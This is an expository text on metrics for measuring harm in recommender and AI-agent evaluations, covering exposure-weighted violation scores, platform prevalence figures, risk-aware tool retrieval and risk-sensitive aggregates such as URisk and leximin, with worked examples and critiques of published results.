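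The researchers took real requests from Reddit and had a language model infer what each user would want to avoid. They then calculated a risk score from 0 to 1 for every film and user, using parental guides and a public database of content warnings. An item with a risk of 0.66 or more counts as a violation. They report two measures of harm for the top K recommendations, alongside ordinary recall and NDCG:

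violation ratio = violations in the top K / K

S-DCG = sum over ranks r from 1 to K of (1 for a violation, otherwise 0) × 1/log2(r + 1)

S-DCG is DCG with harm in place of gain. A violation adds 1 at rank 1 and 0.387 at rank 5, and a list of five can score at most 2.95. Safe items add nothing to S-DCG or the violation ratio, so they can't offset a violation. Neither measure is normalized against an ideal list, so normalization causes no problems. In the heater example, "good, recalled" and "recalled, good" both have a violation ratio of 50%, but S-DCG is 0.631 for the first list and 1 for the second.

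Hao and colleagues trained small open models to avoid violations. The table gives results for the top five films.

| System | NDCG | Violation ratio | S-DCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.052 | 44.5% | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.063 | 35.1% | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.037 | 21.8% | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SafeCRS | 0.063 | 1.2% | 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SafeCRS | 0.055 | 0.1% | 0.32 |

GPT-5.2 and the trained Llama model had almost the same NDCG, but GPT-5.2's recommendations violated users' limits nearly 30 times as often. With ten recommendations, GPT-5.2 scored somewhat higher on quality (0.082 against 0.074), so the training may have made the Llama model's recommendations slightly less useful further down the list.

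The improvement in safety looks large enough to be real despite several problems with the measurements. Training penalized each violation using the same labels and discount as S-DCG, so the models were optimized for this metric. But human reviewers found violations in fewer than 0.5% of the top ten recommendations from the two trained Qwen models.

The S-DCG figures for those Qwen models are probably wrong, though. Each violation adds at most 1, so S-DCG for five items can't exceed five times the violation ratio. For Qwen2.5-0.5B that limit is 0.0055, but the reported value is 0.32. Its reported S-DCG for ten items, 0.35, would require a violation ratio of at least 3.5%, far higher than the human reviewers found.

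The NDCG quality scores may also have rewarded models for recommending films the user wanted to avoid. In a sample of 50 test cases, annotators judged that the films counted as correct answers fell within the user's limit in only 74% of cases.

On games, Gemma3-27B had a violation ratio of 0.2%, about a tenth of the trained Llama model's 1.9%. But it found less than 1% of the games that counted as correct, while the trained model found 27%. Hao and colleagues explain that a system can get a very low violation ratio by recommending games that aren't in the catalogue, since those have no labels and can't register as violations. This may also be why three of the four models they trained had higher violation ratios on games after training than before.

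The labels for games are also lenient. A game's risk is 0 if none of its content warnings match what the user wants to avoid. Otherwise the risk depends on the age rating, and a Teen rating gives 0.6. That is below the 0.66 threshold for a violation, so a Teen-rated game with a blood warning never counts as one, even if the user wants to avoid blood and needs games suitable for a child.

For a safety evaluation, separate scores like these are the best of the three designs, as long as the evaluator also reports usefulness and the share of items with no label. Both are needed because an empty list and a list that nobody has checked each have a violation ratio of 0. Adding a position-weighted score such as S-DCG makes sense when a person will look mainly at the top few films. If the agent passes the whole list to another program, which might act on any item, the plain count of violations is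 safer.

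## Measuring how much harmful material is shown, and to whom

Position-weighted scores such as S-DCG depend on an assumption about how people read lists, known as a browsing model. The model gives each rank a weight for how likely the reader is to look there, and an item's exposure is the attention it can expect to receive. An evaluator can use the same weights to estimate how much of that attention goes to harmful items:

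harmful-exposure share = total weight of the harmful items / total weight of all items shown

### Browsing models

The table gives this share for a list of five items with one harmful item. The logarithmic weights are the discounts from the heater example. The last two columns are for a reader who moves on to the next item with a fixed probability, called patience.

| Rank of the harmful item | Plain count | Logarithmic weights | Patience 0.8 | Patience 0.5 |
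|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 34% | 30% | 52% |
| 2 | 20% | 21% | 24% | 26% |
| 3 | 20% | 17% | 19% | 13% |
| 4 | 20% | 15% | 15% | 6% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% | 12% | 3% |

When one of five items is harmful, a plain count gives 20% wherever the item is ranked. With logarithmic weights, the item takes about 34% of the exposure at rank 1 and 17% at rank 3. The choice of reader model also matters a good deal, because assuming impatient readers gives a harmful item at rank 5 very little weight.

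*Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) also uses a model in which readers may stop searching when an item satisfies them. Suppose patience is 0.8, and 70% of readers stop at a good heater but nobody stops at a desk fan. A recalled heater at rank 2 has an exposure of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 if the good heater is ranked first, and 0.8 if the fan is. The model seems realistic for shopping, but readers can also stop at the recalled heater. A reader who does has probably decided to buy it, which is worse than glancing at it.

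*Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that items that look different from the rest draw more attention than their rank predicts. A recalled heater with a large discount badge might therefore get more exposure than any of these models would estimate.

Weighting violations by rank sometimes makes no difference. In the SafeCRS results for films, GPT-5.2's S-DCG was 35% of the maximum, the same as its violation ratio, and GPT-4's two figures were both about 44%. Unsuitable films were apparently spread fairly evenly over the top five ranks.

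The harmful share can also change when the reader's exposure to harm stays the same. If the harmful item is at rank 1 and the agent drops the last three safe items, the harmful share rises from 34% to 61%, although the reader is no more likely to see the harmful item. Reporting the total weight of the harmful items alongside the share would show that exposure hasn't changed.

### Fairness to the people behind the items

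Researchers developed exposure measures mainly to treat the providers of items fairly, meaning the people who sell the products, record the songs or apply for the jobs. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give the example of six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first. With logarithmic weights, the men get 64% of the exposure and the women 36%, even though their average relevance differs by only 0.03. (Singh and Joachims describe this as 30% less exposure for the women, but by their own weights it is 45% less.)

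No single ranking can fix this, because one provider has to come first. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, therefore want each provider's total attention over a series of rankings to be proportional to its total relevance. A provider who ranks too low in one ranking can rank higher in a later one. Diaz and colleagues instead consider repeated rankings for the same request. An item's expected exposure is its average exposure over those rankings, and they want items with the same relevance grade to have equal expected exposure. A system can achieve this by shuffling those items from one ranking to the next.

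These goals don't suit harmful items. A system that gave equal exposure to equally relevant items would show the recalled heater as often as the good one. Making up for low exposure later is reasonable for a seller, but showing a safe list later doesn't help a customer who has already bought a fire risk. Shuffling a list of five brings a harmful item's expected share of exposure to 20%, which is lower than before if the item used to be first but higher if it used to be last. An evaluator can still use the weights and the averaging, but the target exposure for a harmful item should usually be zero.

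Expected exposure is still useful for agents, since they may return a different list each time. Suppose an agent puts the recalled heater first in half its runs and leaves it out of the rest. The heater's expected share of exposure is 17%, the same as if the agent had put it third every time. An evaluator who reports only the expected value can't tell an unreliable agent from a consistently mediocre one.

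### Harmful views on large platforms

Social media companies can estimate exposure by counting views, without a browsing model. Facebook (2019) defines prevalence as the share of all views that are of content breaking its rules. It samples views and has the content labelled, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. The company compares measuring prevalence to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

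Sampling views also catches harm that nobody detected at the time. When YouTube (2021) first published its own version, the violative view rate, it also said that automated systems flagged 94% of the violating content it detected. A company could report a similarly high figure while missing most violating videos. The violative view rate includes views of the missed videos if reviewers recognize them in the sample.

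YouTube put the rate at 0.16% to 0.18% for late 2020, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000. According to the NZ Herald, it had been 0.63% to 0.72% three years earlier. Even a small percentage is a lot of views on a platform that large, but YouTube would not disclose the total number of views, the newspaper reported.

More recent figures from other companies are also well below 1%. Snap reported a rate of about 0.01% for the second half of 2025. On Facebook, violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21% of views in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15% to 0.16% at the end of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the rise to real-world events, so harmful exposure can increase even when a system's filtering has not gotten worse.

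Each company applies its own rules, so these numbers don't show that Snapchat is safer than Facebook. Facebook's figure covers one kind of content, while Snap's covers violations of any of its guidelines. YouTube's rate omits spam and livestreams, as Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* explain. A company's figures can also shift when its rules change. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised YouTube's rate in 2025.

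Changes in labelling can have the same effect. On Instagram, the reported prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says prevalence "appeared to increase" because of changes to reviewer training and workflows. YouTube's confidence intervals don't account for reviewers' mistakes, so a narrow interval doesn't rule out an apparent change caused by labelling.

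Agent evaluators could adopt the method for agents already in use by sampling and labelling real runs. A benchmark usually counts each task once, however common the task is in practice. Suppose an agent does harm on 10 of 1,000 benchmark tasks, all of them password resets, which make up 20% of real requests. If it does harm on every real reset too, its harm rate is 1% on the benchmark and at least 20% in use.

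The sample has to be large, though. With simple random sampling, an interval as narrow as YouTube's 0.16% to 0.18% would require about 650,000 labelled views. Few agent evaluations have close to that many runs.

Facebook counts views because content does harm by being seen. An action such as deleting a customer's records does harm whether or not anyone sees it, so for such actions the evaluator should count the harmful runs and the people they affect.

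### One average, different users

Prevalence is an average over everyone's views. An average harmful exposure of 1% could mean that 1% of what each user sees is harmful, or that one user in a hundred sees only harmful material and the rest see none. The table also includes a case between these two.

| Who sees the harm | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | Users with any harmful exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
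| Every user, 1% each | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| One user in 10, 10% each | 1% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| One user in 100, 100% each | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023), in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, argue that evaluators should report how results vary across users, because there is no such thing as an average user. They tested three recommenders on 1,500 people. The highest mean score was 0.061, but the median for that recommender was 0.021, and at least a tenth of its users got a score of 0. Most users therefore got much worse recommendations than the mean suggests.

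Ekstrand and colleagues also compare pairs of search engines. In one pair, the mean scores differed by 0.003, which was statistically significant, but no query's score changed by more than about 0.04, so users would be unlikely to notice. In the other pair, the mean difference of 0.06 was not significant, yet the scores on some queries fell by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ekstrand and colleagues suggest reporting percentiles as well as the mean. That works well for measuring usefulness, but it can miss rare harm. In the table, the 95th percentile is lowest when the harm is most concentrated, because all the affected users are above it. Here it is more informative to report the share of users who saw more harmful material than a stated limit, and how much those users saw.

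Concentrated harm isn't necessarily worse. If everyone sees the same number of items and every view of a recalled heater is equally likely to lead to a purchase, the expected number of purchases is the same in all three rows. But if harm builds up with repetition, as it may with content about self-harm, the last row is by far the worst.

Some of the variation between users will be due to chance. If each user sees 100 items and each item independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, about 37% of users will see no harmful items and about 2% will see four or more. An evaluator who looked only at that 2% might wrongly conclude that the agent treats them differently. Checking whether the same users are still affected the following month would help distinguish chance from a real difference in treatment.

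The evaluator also has to decide whether to average over views or users. In Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, a person who sees the same post every morning for a week counts as seven views but one viewer. Suppose 99 people watch 10 videos each, all harmless, and one person watches 1,010, of which 200 are harmful. Harmful videos account for 10% of views, but the average of the 100 users' rates is only 0.2%. Averaging over views gives the heaviest user just over half the weight, while averaging over users gives that person one hundredth, which makes the problem look tiny.

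An item can also be harmful to some users and fine for others. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) arranges expected exposure in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Adding up a column gives the total exposure of one provider's item, which is what matters for fairness to providers. To measure harm, the evaluator can label each combination of user and item, and calculate the harmful share for each row:

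user's harmful-exposure share = exposure of items harmful to that user / exposure of all items shown to that user

Suppose a shopping agent puts a peanut bar first in everyone's list of five snacks, and one customer in a hundred has a peanut allergy. The harmful-exposure share is 34% for customers with the allergy, but only 0.34% when averaged over all customers. An evaluator who groups the rows by allergy will notice the difference immediately, but only if someone recorded the allergies.

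### Risky tools in an agent's shortlist

An agent may have thousands of tools, so a retrieval system often picks a few that seem relevant and the agent chooses from those. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, treat this shortlist as a form of exposure. They rated 6,108 tools on a scale from 1 (read-only, with no sensitive access) to 5 (capable of large-scale harm). They count tools rated 3 or higher as risky. Level 3 covers access to sensitive data and lasting changes to files or records.

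They measure exposure as the average share of the top five places that go to risky tools. Every place counts equally, which suits an agent that may use any tool on the list. They also calculate an sNDCG that gives no gain to tools at levels 4 and 5. The table shows their results for UltraTool, a benchmark with 2,032 tools and 1,000 test requests. Each row after the first adds something to the version above it.

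| Version | NDCG@5 | sNDCG@5 | Risky-tool exposure | Needed risky tool found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original retriever | 0.429 | 0.426 | 0.176 | not reported |
| Training for relevance | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.188 | 0.660 |
| Penalty for predicted risk | 0.551 | 0.552 | 0.138 | 0.506 |
| Scores shared among related tools | 0.562 | 0.565 | 0.145 | 0.489 |
| Rule filter | 0.522 | 0.535 | 0.073 | 0.397 |

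After training for relevance, NDCG rose from 0.429 to 0.558 and risky-tool exposure rose from 0.176 to 0.188. The rise in exposure could easily be due to chance, since exposure in a later version had a standard deviation of 0.028 across three training runs. But the results give no sign that better relevance made the shortlists safer.

The rule filter cut exposure to 0.073, a much larger drop than chance would explain. Part of the drop follows from the filter's design. The filter uses the same risk labels as the exposure measure and allows at most one risky tool in each shortlist, so no shortlist could score above 0.2.

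The last column shows the filter's drawback. Some requests need a risky tool, such as one that deletes a file the user wants gone. The share of those requests with at least one needed risky tool in the shortlist fell from 0.660 after relevance training to 0.397 with the filter. An agent can't complete such a task if the tool it needs isn't in the shortlist.

Li and colleagues also report exposure separately for requests that need a risky tool and requests that don't.

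| Version | Exposure when no risky tool is needed | Exposure when one is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training for relevance | 0.026 | 0.472 |
| Rule filter | 0.010 | 0.175 |

These figures imply that about 90% of the exposure after relevance training came from requests that needed a risky tool. The overall figure of 0.188 is therefore a poor measure of how often the retriever offered risky tools for harmless requests, which it rarely did.

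They also reveal a problem with the filter. It allows only one risky tool per shortlist, so an exposure of 0.175 means that about 87% of the shortlists in that group contained one. Only about 40% contained one that the request needed, so in nearly half of these requests the filter let through the wrong risky tool. The filter works down the ranking and generally keeps the first risky tool it reaches, so it drops a needed tool that ranks slightly lower. The one-tool limit also means that a request that needs two risky tools can never get both.

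Li and colleagues accept that a cautious setting lowers the success rate, and leave the choice to whoever deploys the system. That is reasonable, but it means an evaluator shouldn't report the exposure figure alone. It would be much more informative to report exposure on requests that don't need risky tools together with the success rate on requests that do. Meta similarly publishes a measure of over-enforcement beside prevalence, since a platform could reduce prevalence by removing many harmless posts.

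sNDCG would have been a poor substitute. Unneeded risky tools had no gain to lose, and sNDCG stayed within 0.013 of NDCG in every row (above it in the last three, because of its faulty denominator), while exposure varied by a factor of more than two. A developer choosing by sNDCG would pick the version with an exposure of 0.145 over the one with 0.073.

No agent ran any tools in these tests, so they measure the opportunity for harm rather than harm itself. Li and colleagues tested 30 requests for which the right tool was safe but easy to confuse with similar risky tools. The filtered version reduced exposure from 0.393 with the original retriever to 0.111, while NDCG fell from 0.658 to 0.478. A capable agent might have ignored the risky tools even without the filter.

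The risk labels are another weak point. Three AI models rated every tool from its name and description, and the researchers reviewed cases where the ratings differed by two levels or more. A human expert then independently rated 150 tools and matched the final label on only 60% of them. The weighted kappa was 0.362, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa tends to be low when most items fall into a few categories, and about 94% of these tools are in the bottom two levels. But the expert's rating and the label differed by at least two levels for almost a quarter of the sample.

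Those larger disagreements were mostly about tools with vaguely described access to personal, financial or health data, which the expert considered riskier. If the expert is right, the exposure figures undercount the risky tools in the shortlists, and the filter is letting some of them through as safe. Fixing this takes less work than fixing most labelling problems, because each tool needs only one label, however many requests it appears in. A few people could check all 2,032 tools in UltraTool, starting with the ones that handle personal data.

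## Averaging over tasks without losing the worst ones

An average over tasks can hide a few disasters, just as an average over users can. Search researchers have looked for alternatives to the plain mean since at least 2004. In *Optimizing a Ranker for a Risk-Oriented Objective*, a Microsoft patent application, Bennett, Collins-Thompson and Wang (2013) argue that people tend to remember extremely poor results, so a search engine with a good average can still seem bad.

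The alternatives give bad results more influence on the score. But researchers designed them for unhelpful results, and some behave oddly when the scores measure harm.

### The geometric mean

The geometric mean multiplies the task scores instead of adding them:

geometric mean = (product of the T task scores)^(1/T)

In a geometric mean, doubling any task's score has the same effect, however low the score was. Raising one task from 0.05 to 0.10 helps as much as raising another from 0.40 to 0.80, whereas in an arithmetic mean the second change counts eight times as much.

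*Overview of the TREC 2004 Robust Retrieval Track* (Voorhees, 2005) describes the geometric mean as a new measure. The track focused on searches that engines handled badly, and the measure showed promise of giving those searches suitable emphasis while staying fairly stable. It became the main measure a year later, according to *Overview of the TREC 2005 Robust Retrieval Track* (Voorhees, 2006). In TREC's *Robust track results*, one entry from RMIT University has a plain mean of 0.160 and a geometric mean of 0.066. The two means are equal only when every topic has the same score, so the gap suggests that some topics scored far below the average.

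A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are. Evaluators therefore replace zeros with a small positive floor, and the result depends on the floor they choose. Suppose an agent scores 0.5 on each of 50 tasks and zero on a 51st. The plain mean falls from 0.50 to 0.49. The geometric mean falls to 0.40 if the floor is 0.00001, the value Voorhees used, and to 0.46 if the floor is 0.01.

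The geometric mean also adds nothing to the completion rate when each task has one pass-or-fail result. With a floor of 0.00001, the three invented agents score 0.316 (A), 0.178 (B) and 0.003 (C), the same order as their completion rates. The geometric mean is useful only with graded scores, such as a completion rate for each task over repeated attempts.

An evaluator who applies the geometric mean to harm scores has to reverse the scale first. If 0 means harmless, the safest tasks have the lowest scores, so the geometric mean would emphasize them over the most harmful ones.

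### Losses against a baseline

A new version of a search engine can have a better average and still give worse results for many searches. Wang, Bennett and Collins-Thompson (2012), in *Robust Ranking Models via Risk-Sensitive Optimization*, describe this as a common problem and train ranking models to avoid it. TREC later adopted their measure under the name URisk. It compares a system with a baseline task by task:

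URisk = [sum of improvements − (1 + α) × sum of losses] / number of tasks

An improvement is the amount by which the system beats the baseline on a task, and a loss is the amount by which it falls short. Both are positive numbers. The evaluator chooses α, which sets the extra weight on losses. With α = 0, URisk is the system's mean score minus the baseline's.

The version of the formula that Collins-Thompson and colleagues printed in their 2014 overview has a sign error. It subtracts losses that are already negative, so anyone who follows it literally will reward a system for getting worse. The patent application has the signs right, and TREC's published scores evidently follow the intended version, since many are negative and the printed formula can't produce negative scores.

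A real case shows what URisk adds to the mean. TREC's *Web Track, Risk-sensitive Task results* cover an entry called ICTNET14RSR2, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. On NDCG@20, which is NDCG for the top 20 results, it scored +0.0252 against a baseline from the Terrier search engine at α = 0, and −0.1836 at α = 5. These two figures are enough to recover the average improvement and the average loss:

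improvement − loss = 0.0252

improvement − 6 × loss = −0.1836

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 5 × loss = 0.2088. Averaged over all 50 search topics, the loss is therefore 0.042 and the improvement is 0.067. The entry beats the baseline on average, but URisk turns negative once losses count more than 1.6 times as much as improvements (α above 0.6).

On another metric, ERR@20, which mainly rewards putting a good result near the top, the entry's average was within 0.0001 of the baseline's. The same calculation gives an average improvement and an average loss of about 0.036 each. Someone who saw only the two overall averages would conclude that nothing had changed.

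URisk doesn't show how the losses are distributed. The losses on NDCG@20 add up to about 2.1 over the 50 topics. That total could come from 21 topics that each fell by 0.1, which users might hardly notice, or from three that each fell by 0.7.

### The choice of baseline

TREC also supplied a baseline from a second search engine, Indri. The table adds TREC's results for uogTrDwsts, an entry from the University of Glasgow, and the average improvements and losses they imply.

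| Baseline | Entry | α = 0 | α = 5 | Average improvement | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | ICTNET14RSR2 | 0.025 | −0.184 | 0.067 | 0.042 |
| Terrier | uogTrDwsts | 0.015 | −0.242 | 0.066 | 0.051 |
| Indri | ICTNET14RSR2 | 0.042 | −0.200 | 0.090 | 0.048 |
| Indri | uogTrDwsts | 0.032 | −0.186 | 0.076 | 0.044 |

Collins-Thompson and colleagues found that the order of entries changed considerably with the baseline. At α = 5, ICTNET14RSR2 is the better entry when the baseline is Terrier but the worse one when it is Indri. Another entry, ICTNET14RSR1, came first of 12 against Indri and ninth against Terrier.

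All 12 entries had negative scores against both baselines at α = 5. A team that resubmitted one of the baselines would have scored 0 against it, higher than every entry's score.

Swapping the two systems makes this preference for the status quo clearer. If ICTNET14RSR2 were the baseline and Terrier the newcomer, Terrier's URisk would be 0.042 − 6 × 0.067, or about −0.36. Each system looks risky as a replacement for the other. Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, points out that subtracting one URisk from the other removes the penalty. The result is the difference between the means, multiplied by 2 + α.

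Favouring the current system can be reasonable when people depend on it, because breaking a familiar task may harm them more than an equal improvement elsewhere would help them. It makes less sense when choosing between two agents that nobody uses yet.

### TRisk, ZRisk and GeoRisk

URisk doesn't indicate whether a result could be due to chance. Dinçer, Macdonald and Ounis addressed this in *Hypothesis Testing for the Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Retrieval Systems* (2014) with TRisk:

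TRisk = URisk / standard error of URisk

With α = 0, this is the statistic from an ordinary paired t-test. A value below −2 indicates a significant risk, and one above 2 a significant benefit. The method can also identify individual topics that contribute significant risk, which is probably more useful to a developer than the overall figure.

To reduce the dependence on one baseline, Dinçer, Macdonald and Ounis (2016), in *Risk-Sensitive Evaluation and Learning to Rank Using Multiple Baselines*, proposed comparing each system with many others at once. Their measure, ZRisk, borrows the expected values of a chi-squared test:

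expected score = system's total × task's total / total for all systems and tasks

ZRisk = sum of standardized improvements − (1 + α) × sum of standardized losses

Here an improvement or loss is the difference between the actual and expected scores. Standardizing means dividing that difference by a measure of how much such scores vary.

The expected score depends partly on the system's own total, so ZRisk measures how uneven a system is, not how good it is. Suppose system X scores 0.8 and 0.4 on two tasks, and system Y scores 0.4 and 0.2. X's expected score on the first task is 1.2 × 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.8, which equals its actual score, and the other three scores also match their expected values. Both systems therefore have a ZRisk of 0, although X scores twice as high on each task.

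GeoRisk brings the average back in:

GeoRisk = √(mean score × Φ(ZRisk / number of tasks))

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns ZRisk into a number between 0 and 1. Since Φ(0) is 0.5, X gets √(0.6 × 0.5) = 0.55 and Y gets √(0.3 × 0.5) = 0.39.

Neither ZRisk nor GeoRisk is a good choice for measuring harm. If the figures for X and Y were harm rates, X would be twice as harmful on every task, but ZRisk would still be 0 for both. GeoRisk would reflect the difference if the evaluator reversed the scale, but a high enough mean can offset a few very bad tasks.

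### Problems with α and the names

In *On The Pluses and Minuses of Risk*, Benham, Moffat and Culpepper criticize several features that these measures share. In ten papers, they found five different sets of values for α, ranging from 1 to 20. Researchers had chosen the values out of experimental caution, without asking users how much a bad result bothers them. Benham and colleagues suggest α = 1 as a reference point, because behavioural economics research found that people feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. They add that people may not respond to search results as they do to money, and that this would need testing with users.

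The "plus one" can also cause mistakes. The formula weights losses by 1 + α because a loss already lowers the ordinary mean once, and α measures the additional penalty. This means α = 2 triples the weight of losses and α = 0.5 raises it by half, though a reader could easily assume that they double and halve it. The patent application also includes a version in which α is the whole weight, so α = 1 there means the same as α = 0 at TREC.

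The names are misleading too, because a high URisk is good. Benham and colleagues propose reversing the sign so that a higher number means more risk, and replacing 1 + α with a single weight. Both changes seem sensible, especially when measuring harm, because a reader who gets the direction wrong could choose the more dangerous agent.

They also tested whether losses should count in proportion to their size. With losses weighted double, URisk treats ten losses of 0.1 the same as one loss of 1.0. Benham and colleagues tried a smooth curve that nearly ignores small differences:

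weight of a difference x = 1.384x³ − 0.517x² + 0.116x

Under this curve, a loss of 1.0 still has a weight of about −2, but ten losses of 0.1 add up to only −0.18.

Replacing the straight penalty with the smooth one changed the ranking of entries to TREC's 2012 Web Track only a little under URisk and GeoRisk. The two orders had a similarity of 0.90 for URisk and 0.94 for GeoRisk, where 1 means complete agreement, but only 0.32 for ZRisk. Two of the eight leading entries came out slightly ahead of the baseline with the straight penalty and slightly behind with the smooth one. None of the eight differed significantly from the baseline on TRisk under either penalty.

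These results cover one collection and one metric, as Benham and colleagues acknowledge. The scores also measured search quality, and the shape of the penalty could matter much more for harm. Under a straight penalty, some number of notes sent to the wrong colleague would count as much as a lost set of medical records, but it isn't obvious that a hundred such notes do as much harm.

### The mean of the worst tasks

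Another approach is to average only the worst results. In finance this is called conditional value at risk, or expected shortfall:

worst-fraction mean = sum of the k worst scores / k

where k is a chosen share of the tasks, such as 5%. A related measure, value at risk, gives the score at the edge of that group and says nothing about how bad the results beyond it are.

Collins-Thompson, Bennett and colleagues (2014), in *TREC 2014 Web Track Guidelines*, planned to report the average loss over the worst 25% of failures, where a failure is any topic on which the system does worse than the baseline. This measure can improve when a system fails more often. Suppose a system has four losses, one of 0.4 and three of 0.1. The worst quarter is the single loss of 0.4. If an update adds four more losses of 0.1, the worst quarter contains two losses, which average 0.25. Averaging over a fixed share of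 all tasks, rather than of failures, avoids this.

For harm, the evaluator sorts the tasks by severity and averages the most harmful ones. The table shows this average for Agent A (29 minor harms and 1 severe) and Agent B (1 minor and 3 severe). A severe harm again counts as much as k minor ones.

| Tasks included | Agent A's total | Agent B's total | B is more harmful if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|
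| All 1,000 | 29 + k | 1 + 3k | 14 |
| Worst 10 (1%) | 9 + k | 1 + 3k | 4 |
| Worst 3 (0.3%) | 2 + k | 3k | 1 |
| Worst 1 (0.1%) | k | k | never (always equal) |

As the evaluator narrows the group, the weight k matters less because A's many minor harms drop out. With the worst 1%, anyone who thinks a severe harm is more than four times as bad as a minor one will consider B more harmful. But the result now depends partly on the fraction instead of the weight, and the fraction is just as hard to justify. A developer who wants one agent to look better could choose the fraction after seeing the results, so the evaluator should fix it before the test.

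Even within the worst group, a higher score can still offset a lower one. Diaz gives an example with eight queries, where the two lowest scores are 0.10 and 0.05 for one system and 0.30 and 0 for another. The second system has the higher average over its worst quarter, even though it failed one query completely.

### Comparing systems by their worst results

Diaz takes the idea further and compares systems by their single worst result. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, Diaz argues that people who don't know which outcome they will receive would choose the arrangement whose worst outcome is least bad. Diaz also notes that librarians' codes of ethics often include a principle of equal access, and argues that people who use a plain mean adopt a different principle, utilitarianism, usually without stating it.

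The minimum alone is a poor measure because so many systems tie. In one TREC test from 2021, 83% of entries tied on their lowest NDCG@10. Diaz therefore recommends leximin, short for "lexicographic minimum":

1. Sort each system's scores from worst to best.
2. Compare the two worst scores. If they differ, prefer the system with the higher one.
3. If they are equal, compare the second-worst scores, and so on until two scores differ.

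The table combines two of Diaz's examples to show how three rules order the same systems.

| System | Scores | Mean | Geometric mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The mean gives the order X, Y, Z. The geometric mean puts Y first but still places X above Z, despite X's score of 0.1. Leximin gives the order Y, Z, X.

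Diaz compared these rules on 24 sets of TREC entries and three collections of recommender systems, using average precision, a score that rewards putting relevant items high in the list. A correlation of 1 in the table means that the rankings are identical.

| Data | Systems | Tied on their worst score | Leximin and geometric mean | Leximin and mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Track, 2004 | 110 | 54 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
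| Deep Learning documents, 2021 | 66 | 21 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| MovieLens (films) | 21 | 21 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| LibraryThing (books) | 21 | 21 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

On most of the TREC data, leximin and the mean ranked the entries quite differently. One entry fell from 6th by the mean to 36th by leximin, and another rose from 31st to 9th.

The recommender results are closer, partly because of ties. When every system scores 0 for many users, leximin ranks the system with the fewest zeros highest, so it effectively counts complete failures. The same thing happened on the Robust Track data with NDCG@10, where all 110 entries tied on their worst score. Leximin's order there was almost identical (0.987) to ranking entries by how often they put at least one relevant result in the top ten.

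Leximin may decide between two systems based on one topic, so its ranking could be unreliable even if it separates every pair. Diaz treats its small number of ties as evidence that it is sensitive, but the experiments don't test whether another sample of topics would give the same order. Diaz acknowledges that leximin is not a statistical measure and suggests smoothing it by comparing averages of several neighbouring scores, which becomes a comparison of plain means if each average covers all the scores.

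Leximin is easy to apply to severity labels. The evaluator counts the severe harms first and looks at the minor ones only if the agents tie. Agent A has one severe harm and Agent B has three, so Agent A ranks higher. The evaluator doesn't need a value for k, only the order of the categories, which is usually the part of a severity scale that people agree on.

Diaz shows that with only two possible scores, leximin always gives the same order as the mean. Leximin therefore doesn't help an evaluator who has labelled runs only "harmful" or "not harmful". The worst-fraction mean can't reverse the order either, although it can create ties.

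### Measuring harm against a baseline

In the URisk family, risk means doing worse than a baseline, and TREC measured "worse" by effectiveness. An update that makes an agent more harmful but equally effective therefore shows no risk at all. An evaluator can fix this by using harm scores instead:

harm URisk = [sum of reductions in harm − (1 + α) × sum of increases in harm] / number of tasks

Suppose the baseline is Agent A, with 30 harmful runs on 1,000 tasks, and every harm counts as 1. The table shows four possible updates.

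| Update | Harmful runs | Reductions | Increases | α = 0 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm on the same 30 tasks | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten harms move to other tasks | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.050 |
| Ten harms disappear | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Ten disappear, two new ones appear | 22 | 10 | 2 | 0.008 | −0.002 |

The first row shows the main limit of these measures. The update is as harmful as the baseline, so it scores 0 for any α. An agent that lost 30 customers' records would look safe when compared with an older version that lost the same 30. TRisk and GeoRisk don't solve this, and using many baselines doesn't help if all are harmful.

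In the second row, the harm rate hasn't changed, but the measure shows that ten tasks that used to be safe now end in harm. People who relied on the agent for those tasks had no reason to expect trouble, and a developer would want to know before releasing the update.

The fourth row's negative score at α = 5 is harder to defend, because the update reduces harmful runs from 30 to 22. Some weight on new harms is reasonable, since users may have learned to avoid the old ones. But a weight of six seems excessive if the harms are equally severe, because it would block an update that prevents ten harms and causes two.

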